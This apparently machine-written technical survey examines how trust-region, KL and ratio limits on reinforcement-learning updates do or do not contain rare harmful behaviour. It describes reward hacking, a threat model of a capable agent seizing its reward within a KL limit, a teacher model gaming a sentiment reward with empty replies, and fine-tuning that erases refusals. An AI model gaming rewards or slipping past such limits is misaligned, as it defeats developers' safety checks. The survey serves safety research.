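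Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following the theory would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the states visited. It learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and to play Atari games, and it usually improved steadily. The theorem does not cover the averaged limit, so the evidence for this reliability is experimental. With a limit of 0.01 on the average, a single TRPO step could make a robot that rarely passes the stairwell door start entering the stairwell almost every time it passes.

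### Adding a limit on cost

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, came closer to the idea of an envelope. Their agent incurs costs as well as earning rewards, and its expected total cost must stay below a limit *d*. For the delivery robot, each entry into the stairwell might cost 1. Every training step maximises the surrogate reward while keeping the predicted cost below *d* and the average KL divergence from the current policy below δ. They prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

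*d* + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε now measures how much the new policy can raise the expected cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and the same γ and ε as before, the permitted excess is about 1,400. Yet a robot that incurs at most 1 per step cannot run up a discounted cost above 100, whatever it does. Reducing the guaranteed excess to 1 would require a δ of about five billionths.

Achiam and colleagues also found the guaranteed version of their update too slow to use. Their practical version stayed within its cost limits in simulated locomotion tasks, using policies with several thousand weights.

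The permitted excess does not build up over training, because the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost afresh at every step and compares it with the same *d*. Each check needs new data from the latest policy, so the algorithm cannot approve later updates in advance. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally enter the stairwell.

### Why PPO's clipping does not enforce a trust region

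TRPO needs second-order information about the network, which is expensive to compute for large models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a cheaper substitute. For each sampled action, PPO takes the policy ratio *r* between the updated policy and the one that collected the data, along with an estimate *A* of the action's advantage. It then maximises the average of

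min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*) · *A*),

where *c* is often 0.2. Suppose an action turned out well and *A* = 1. The objective rises as *r* goes from 1 to 1.2 and is flat after that, so the algorithm gains nothing by making the action still more likely. For an action with *A* = −1, the objective stops rising once *r* has fallen to 0.8.

The flat part removes the incentive for the policy to go further but doesn't stop it. Every ratio starts at 1, where clipping has no effect, so the learning rate alone determines how far the first step goes. Later steps on other examples change the same weights and can push the ratio further out. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that the clipped example no longer contributes to the gradient, so nothing pulls the ratio back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore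 concludes that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, suggests adding a KL term to hold the policy in place.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a language model has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though less than one percentage point of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within a 20% limit even though 19 percentage points have moved.

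Their alternative, DPPO, limits the change in probability itself. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a KL limit and calculates the range of probabilities it allows for each token. Both groups want the probabilities of rare tokens to rise faster, because such tokens often lead to new lines of reasoning. The table shows how far each rule would let a token's probability move in one step if training followed it exactly.

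| Change in the token's probability | PPO, 20% clip | DPPO, limit of 0.2 | BandPO, KL limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| Rise from 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Fall from 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Someone who wants to preserve a safety property might prefer the older rule that these papers aim to replace. If the base model begins a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000, a limit of 0.2 on the absolute change would let that rise to about one in five in a single step. The newer rules can make training faster and more stable but still be worse at containing rare behaviour.

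### Bounds for language models

Training on language models usually gives one reward for a whole answer and doesn't discount it. That makes γ equal to 1 and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² infinite, so newer bounds use the number of tokens, *T*, instead. Qi and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error is at most 2ξ*T*(*T* − 1)α², where ξ is the largest possible reward. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, with ξ = 1 and α = 0.01, this is about 200. They also prove a bound of 4ξ times the expected total variation summed over the answer. For the same answer, that bound is below 1 only if the average variation per token is below 0.00025.

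*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers answers of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The classical formula gives an error of up to 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's best new bound gives 4.1, under further assumptions that include a total variation of at most 0.05 between the old and new distributions over whole answers. This is still more than the reward could change, though the paper calls the guarantee "non-vacuous". The assumption about whole answers is more informative than the bound, since it directly implies that the average reward changes by at most 0.05.

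Trust region masking discards a sampled answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. One of the successful experiments used a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the calculation. At 0.05, the classical formula gives about 840,000, and the new formulas that rely only on the threshold give about 2,600.

The bounds also require the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach, while masking checks only the sampled answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not apply if this condition fails, and that masking has nothing to discard if it holds everywhere. They offer a weaker guarantee that does not require the condition but subtracts the share of answers discarded. At a discard rate of 30%, the highest they recommend, it subtracts 0.3, where the maximum reward is 1. They also prove that no limit on the average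 divergence can limit the largest one, so the problem at the stairwell door is general.

### What the experiments measured

Trust regions stabilise the training of language models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-weight model, on mathematics problems. PPO's clipping made training less stable, while masking kept it stable and scores kept improving. Loose limits on the largest divergence (0.1) and the average divergence (0.002) worked when used together, but neither worked alone.

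Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common in this work, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. At most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse. In these updates, the model was trained on a poor answer and one token's probability fell by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates prevented the collapse.

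Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Training collapsed again when Qi and colleagues measured departure from the old policy's probabilities as the training program computed them, instead of from the probabilities that had produced the answers. The differences can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. According to Li and colleagues, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through and turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.001. A safety check made with one program may therefore not hold when another program runs the same weights.

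Other recent methods change how the limit acts. Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's cut-off with a smooth penalty that pulls a token's probability back once it has moved too far. They scale the penalty with the advantage, so a larger reward does not shift the point where penalty and reward balance, whereas it would with EWC. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets tighter limits on early tokens, because a change near the start of an answer affects everything after it. It also limits the drift that builds up along the answer.

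Qi et al. and Li et al. judge their methods by training stability, rewards and benchmark scores. A model can do well on all three and still lose a property its developers checked before training.

### Small steps add up

Even a perfectly enforced limit on each step does not limit the total change. With a total variation of 0.01 per step, 100 steps can replace a policy with one that shares none of its actions. Under a KL limit of 0.01 in every state, the robot's probability of entering the stairwell can go from 0.001 to 0.99 in about 20 steps. If each action's probability may change by only 1% of its current value, the same change takes about 1,000 steps, and training runs can easily be longer.

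A guarantee that every training step improves the reward does not prevent this. If the reward favours fast deliveries and the stairs are a shortcut, each training step that moves the policy towards using the stairwell increases the reward.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proves that limiting each update need not limit where the policy ends up. It requires every policy ratio to stay between 2 − C and C, where C is a number between 1 and 2. With C = 1.01, for example, ratios must lie between 0.99 and 1.01. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and each update picks the best policy within the permitted range, as judged by the surrogate. Then performance never falls, and it converges to the best possible. This holds for any C between 1 and 2 and any such initial policy.

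Small steps do help against another problem, which Delgrange and colleagues illustrate with a maze. The agent usually enters an upper corridor but sometimes a lower one. Moving up at the end of the upper corridor earns a bonus, but at the end of the lower one it brings a heavy penalty. An agent that always moves right gets the same reward in both, so its network may represent the two ends as the same state. If it then learns to move up for the bonus, it will do so in both places and earn less than before. In their experiment, PPO merged the two ends and kept moving right, with a return of about 4.8. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, learned to distinguish them and reached about 8.

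DeepSPI also trains a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the model's predicted return and the real return after an update, provided that no policy ratio reaches 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability may therefore rise by only about 1% of its current value. In the maze, they set the clip to match this ratio limit. On 57 Atari games, DeepSPI did better overall than PPO, but they allowed changes of 10% and used a PPO-style objective that only discourages larger ones. The Atari results are therefore good evidence for the algorithm but are not covered by the theorem.

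### Replacing the reference policy

To limit the total change, developers have to measure it against a fixed policy. Many recipes for language models penalize KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. PPO's ratio, by contrast, compares the model only with the version that generated the latest batch of answers.

Some recipes replace the reference policy as well. ProRL, which researchers at NVIDIA published in 2025 for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the model in training. Without these resets, the penalty can eventually dominate the objective and slow learning. After each reset, the measured departure returns to zero, although the model is as far from the base model as before.

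Repeatedly replacing the reference policy would weaken even a hard limit. Under the earlier cap of 2 on the policy ratio, the robot may enter the stairwell with probability at most 0.002. If its owners make the current policy the new reference whenever it reaches the cap, the permitted probability doubles each time, reaching 0.512 after eight replacements.

Developers can safely move the centre of an envelope if they repeat the original check, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for each new box. A reset that only copies the current weights skips this check, so the new reference policy may already have lost the property that the base model had.

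## Limiting total departure from a trusted policy

Limiting how far a learned policy can move from one fixed, trusted policy stops small updates from adding up to a large change. How well the limit protects against rare disasters depends on how it measures that distance. Some limits ensure that events that are rare under the trusted policy stay rare, while others, including the KL limits common in language model training, can let them become fairly likely.

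### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster in one episode out of a million, where an episode is one complete run of the task, such as a delivery or a conversation. Its owners let the updated policy depart from it by a KL divergence of at most 1 nat (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), measured over whole episodes with the updated policy first. Let *x* be the updated policy's chance of disaster. Sorting all episodes into disastrous and harmless ones cannot increase the KL divergence, so *x* must satisfy

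*x* · ln(*x*/10⁻⁶) + (1 − *x*) · ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≤ 1.

The largest solution is about 0.095, so a policy can stay within the limit and still cause a disaster in 9.5% of episodes. Tightening the limit to 0.01 nat still allows about 0.16%, or roughly 1,600 times the original rate. Starting from a safer policy helps little, since a limit of 1 nat would still allow 5.9% if the trusted policy's rate were one in a billion.

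A cap on the policy ratio works much better than a KL limit. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and no complete episode may become more than *e* ≈ 2.718 times as likely under the new policy, the new chance of disaster is at most 2.7 in a million. A KL limit would have to be about a millionth of a nat to guarantee the same.

Rényi divergences are a family of measures that lie between these two. The divergence of order *n* averages the policy ratio raised to the power *n* − 1, then takes the logarithm and divides by *n* − 1. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. KL divergence is the limit as *n* approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is the limit as *n* approaches infinity. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) applies these measures to data privacy, where there is also a concern that a rare event might become common.

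| Limit over a whole episode | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat, trusted policy first | 63% |
| KL of 1 nat, updated policy first | 9.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, 1 nat | 0.13% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10, 1 nat | 9.8 in a million |
| Policy ratio of at most *e* | 2.7 in a million |

### Why an average permits what a maximum forbids

At a disaster rate of 9.5%, a disastrous episode is about 95,000 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. The logarithm of that ratio is 11.5. KL divergence weights this logarithm by the 9.5% probability of disaster, which contributes about 1.09 nats. The harmless episodes are slightly rarer than before and subtract 0.09, for a total of 1 nat. A cap on the probability ratio would reject the same policy because disaster is 95,000 times as likely.

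*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) limits how far a model may depart from a "safe" model that never saw a given copyrighted work. If the ratio of the model's probability to the safe model's is capped for every output, the chance of any event is at most the cap times its chance under the safe model. A KL limit gives a similar bound only if the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average for nearly all outputs. The probability of the exceptions, which are the disasters in the disaster example, must then be added to the bound.

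Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the model's developers did not intend. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that staying close to the reference policy keeps reward hacking rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL limit is small.

Trusted language models have rare failures that training could amplify. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Phi-4 answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.0% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.6% and 74.0%.

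### What a KL penalty does to a rare event

With a KL penalty, training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, restates the known result that the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the one-in-a-million disaster earns a reward of 1 because of a flaw in the reward function, and everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of disaster by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the odds are multiplied by about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%. Halving a penalty that seems adequate can therefore make it fail almost completely.

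Replacing the reference policy has the same effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds of training, each starting with a fresh reference policy, lead to the same optimum as one round with β/*k*. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would take the example from 2.2% to 99.8%. In the paper's experiments, however, the true reward was higher when the reference policy was reset than when it wasn't. The formula describes the end point of training, and actual training may stop far short of it or reach it by a different route.

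Raising the KL penalty weight β makes the model safer but also suppresses useful changes, and sometimes no value of β gives an acceptable balance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small grid games, comparing a safe policy, a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty applied to the states and actions each policy visited, not just to its choice in each state. In two of the games, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both others in any of the ten runs. In the other two, success depended on the game and on how the policy chose its actions.

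### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a decision rule that enforces a cap on the ratio directly. A *q*-quantilizer ranks actions by expected usefulness and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution.

Suppose the delivery robot's trusted distribution consists of the routes that human couriers take, each as probable as it is common. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the routes by speed and keeps the fastest ones until they account for 10% of the couriers' deliveries. It then picks among these in their original proportions. Every route it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other route becomes impossible. (A route on the boundary may be kept in part.)

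Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action *a*, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) any measure of harm that is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/*q*, the expected harm satisfies

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/*q*] · c(a) = (1/*q*) · Σ D(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the couriers' expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof does not depend on the details of *c*, so the developers do not need to know what the harm might be. A quantilizer is also the most useful policy that guarantees this bound for every possible harm. Any policy that gives some action *a* more probability than D(a)/*q* breaks the bound for a harm that only *a* causes. Among policies that respect this cap, the most useful is one that gives the most useful actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

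Lowering *q* makes a quantilizer more useful but riskier. Suppose the couriers' routes score anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under simple imitation would subtract 10,000 from the score. Simple imitation has an average score of 0.50 and an expected loss of 0.01. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95 with an expected loss of up to 0.10, which guarantees an expected net score of at least 0.85. A 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995, but its expected loss can reach 1, so its guarantee falls to −0.005, which is worse than doing nothing.

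A quantilizer is also unlikely to take an action that is very rare in its trusted distribution, even if the action is very good. If couriers take an excellent shortcut once in a billion deliveries, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in ten million. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits on the amount of optimisation to reduce performance so much that they will not be worth using.

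*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers actions whose hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the couriers' routes are fast but cause 100 in damage, and the other half are slow but bring in 100 in goodwill, so the couriers break even on average. A 0.5-quantilizer keeps only the fast routes and loses 100 on every delivery. This breaks the guarantee that it will lose at most twice the couriers' average loss, which here is zero. Carey proves that if the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

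Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained purely for a flawed reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, a 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only game that met the theorem's conditions. The networks only approximated the distributions the theorem describes, and there were few recordings (380 for Video Pinball).

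Best-of-*n* sampling, a common technique for language models, works in a similar way. The model writes *n* answers and a reward function selects the highest-scoring one. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains, a larger *n* gives a higher reward but a larger KL divergence from the original model. With *n* = 100, the divergence is at most about 3.6 nats. A 3.6-nat limit alone would allow a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model to happen 31% of the time. Best-of-100 can raise that chance to at most one in 10,000, because a disastrous answer has to be among the 100 before the reward function can select it.

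These guarantees apply to a single choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster requires an unusual choice every time, ten decisions in a row at *q* = 0.1 can multiply its risk by ten billion. Applying one 0.1-quantilizer to complete plans avoids this compounding, but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

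### SPoRt and the length of the task

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive what a cap on each decision guarantees for a whole episode. If no action in any state becomes more than α times as likely as under the base policy, an episode lasts *T* steps, and the base policy breaks the safety rule with probability at most ε_base, then the updated policy breaks it with probability at most

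ε_task = ε_base · α^*T*.

The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's *T* choices. An update changes only the probabilities of the choices, each of which grows by at most a factor of α. Summing over the sequences that break the rule gives the formula. The formula requires no model of the environment, but it holds only if the environment and the distribution of starting states stay the same.

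With α = 1.1, the bound is 6.7 times the base policy's risk over 20 steps and about 13,800 times over 100 steps. At 100 steps, the bound is informative only if the base policy's risk is below about one in 13,800. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the factor has 42 digits. Keeping the total factor to *e* over 1,000 tokens would require an α no higher than about 1.001.

Some tasks do come this close to the bound. Suppose a policy turns left half the time and crashes only after 20 left turns in a row, a chance of about one in a million. Raising the probability of a left turn from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies the chance of a crash by exactly 1.1²⁰. But in the earlier example, the robot passed the stairwell door 100 times and one bad choice was enough for a violation. A cap of 2 raised the total risk only from 10% to 18%. SPoRt's formula has to cover both cases, so it would use a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ for the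 robot.

Testing gives an upper bound on the base policy's risk. If *N* episodes produce no violations, then with confidence 1 − β the true violation rate is at most ε, where (1 − ε)^*N* = β. Here β is a probability of error, not a penalty. A longer version of the formula allows for some violations. Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 episodes and chose β = 10⁻⁷, which gave ε_base = 0.009. With no violations, the bound would still have been about 0.0016. Certifying a rate of one in a million at that confidence would take about 16 million episodes without a violation.

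SPoRt enforces the cap at every step by calculating both policies' action probabilities and projecting the new policy onto the closest one that keeps the ratio within the limit. The base policy must therefore stay available at run time. Both policies sample actions from normal distributions, and the projected distribution has to be narrower than the base policy's, or the ratio would grow without limit in one of the tails. With a single action variable and α = 1.1, the projected mean can differ from the base policy's mean by only about 0.09 of that policy's standard deviation.

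Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a hazard. To keep α^*T* small, they made the robot decide one-tenth as often as usual and limited episodes to 21 steps. The new objective was to reach the goal faster. At α = 1.12, the bound on the violation rate was about 10%, and successful runs became 2.1% shorter. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 100%.

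The robot was much safer than the bound implied. Over this range, the violation rate estimated from 1,000 test runs was at most about 2.5%. When the new policy was trained with the projection in place, the estimate stayed at 2.5% even at α = 100, and successful runs were 14.3% shorter. A policy trained without regard to safety and projected afterwards was faster still, but at α = 100 its average path crossed the hazard. Training through the projection was therefore safer in this test, but no guarantee supports the measured result at α = 100.

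### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

A language model learns to imitate text that people wrote. If developers trust those people rather than the model, a limit on departure from the model uses the wrong reference policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small divergence between the updated policy and the model, and another between the model and the people, do not guarantee a small divergence between the updated policy and the people.

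Suppose a human courier never takes the stairs, and a model trained to imitate the courier takes them with probability 0.001 but otherwise behaves the same way. KL(courier ‖ model) is about 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. If an updated policy is identical to the model, KL(updated ‖ model) is zero. Yet KL(updated ‖ courier) is infinite, because the updated policy sometimes takes the stairs. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance can't exceed the sum of the distances along a detour.

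Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before, such as the first decision of the year 2030. Once E happens, however careful the demonstrators were, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's lifetime, provided that E and the reward function are simple to describe.

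The proof builds a rival to each explanation of the demonstrators:

- The rival predicts the same behaviour as the original until E happens, and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards.
- If the rival's program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. Nothing observed before E can change this proportion, because both make the same predictions.
- After E, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its prediction to reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that behaves this way has a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator.

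The extra length Δ covers descriptions of E, of the reward function and of a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total departure from the trusted policy would be at most 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per decision over a million decisions. More training data barely helps because, although it rules out events that have already happened, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

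Cohen and colleagues worry about this because they expect near-maximal reward to be dangerous for a very capable agent, which might get it by seizing control of the reward. The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the limit, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute. Developers avoid part of the problem if they have checked the base model itself instead of trusting it as a copy of people, but their tests cover few unprecedented situations.

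Replacing KL divergence with another measure does not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions can gain probability, even if the reference policy is the trusted one itself. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

### The silent teacher

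To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, the original Mixtral played the student, and a small sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies. They enforced a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. An ordinary penalty had not worked, because either the reward outweighed it or the teacher never learned.

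With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each of the student's empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher had moderate success in moving towards the same behaviour.

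In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

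The experiment clearly shows that training can steer a model into simple, repetitive behaviour with little total departure from the base model. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. A limit of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers fall silent that often, which would mean the base model overstates the behaviour it imitates, but they did not measure the rate in the training data. The theorem's argument also concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence was not simple for that reason. Cohen and colleagues say their systems are too weak to confirm the theory directly.

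### A reference policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behavior. It gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation in the set assigns to it. Suppose three explanations assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0 to the stairs, and 0.90, 0.98 and 1 to turning away. The imitator then gives the stairs a probability of 0 and turning away 0.90. With the remaining probability of 0.10, it asks a person for help.

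Using a cautious imitator changes the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the set of explanations contains the true one, the imitator gives every action at most the probability the demonstrators would give it. Any policy within *b* nats of the imitator is then also within *b* nats of the demonstrators. Developers can choose a setting that makes it as likely as they wish that the true explanation stays in the set forever.

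This fixes the gap between the demonstrators and their imitation, but not the weakness of KL divergence. A KL limit completely rules out only what the demonstrators never do. If they cause a disaster once in a million episodes, a limit of 1 nat still allows the new policy to cause disasters in up to 9.5% of episodes.

No one knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. Someone also has to be available to answer its requests, and a policy tied to human behaviour may give up much of what a more capable system could do. The requests become rarer, because the sum over all time of the cube of the asking probability is finite, but the decline can be slow. If the probability fell as *t*^−0.4, the system would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

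*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of asking and the excess risk can approach zero. The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help whenever the current state is too far from those it has already asked about.

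*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that developers can run today. It draws a candidate answer from one of several models and compares the probabilities that the models assign to it. The more the models agree, the more likely the algorithm is to accept the answer. If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it returns no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the *s* safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

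With two models, a checked one and its update, and *s* = 1, this becomes a cap on the ratio for whole answers. With R = 3, a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance in the checked model stays below three in a million, however long the answer. How often the algorithm declines to answer depends on the models' overlap, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. At an overlap of 50%, it declines 12.5% of the time, and at 5% it declines 86% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models can overlap very little, and their experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so risk can build up over many prompts. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify unsafe models during sampling and exclude them.

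### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL limit can fail in another way if the reward function occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model while being no more useful than that model.

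Suppose a reward error larger than *t* has probability 1/*t*². A policy that raises the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about 10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁷), or 0.00016 nats, and the same gain takes even less divergence if it comes from larger, rarer errors. If the probability instead fell as e^−*t*, the same gain would take about 10 nats, however large the errors it came from.

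The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, so its average usefulness hardly changes. The danger for an envelope comes from rare outputs. The example makes a class of them ten million times as likely, and the theorem does not cover what they do.

A bounded reward prevents this failure. Many tasks with checkable answers have one: 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But a bounded reward would not rule out the one-in-a-million disaster described at the start, because that disaster didn't depend on a heavy tail.

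The results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness. If usefulness also has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether optimising the measure harms the goal.

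Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test, on random token strings, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scores unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so a policy could not use these strings to gain much reward with little KL divergence.

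Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. The favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of usefulness, which they probably are not. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

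## Whether language models keep their alignment when fine-tuned close to the original

A language model can stop refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data or after seemingly very small changes to its weights. Keeping an update close to the base model often limits the damage, but some measures of closeness track safety much better than others. The evidence comes from tests, mostly on open models with at most 32 billion weights.

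### Harmless data can remove refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the data was harmless and users meant no harm. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, after which neither model gave an unsafe answer to a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples of everyday instructions, and Llama gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of the requests and Qwen to 67.5%. When the safety training included only 256 refusals, the figures after fine-tuning were 85.7% and 72.4%.

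Heavy training may explain part of this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the Llama model with 10,000 refusals fell from 63% to 47% after 100 examples, and to 28% after 5,000. But the Qwen model lost only five points after 100 examples, so refusals can disappear while most other abilities remain. Llama still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data.

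The fine-tuned model still seems to detect harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's signals at the start of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscore compliant ones. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Developers who test for this kind of damage can therefore repair it with little or no training.

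### Emergent misalignment

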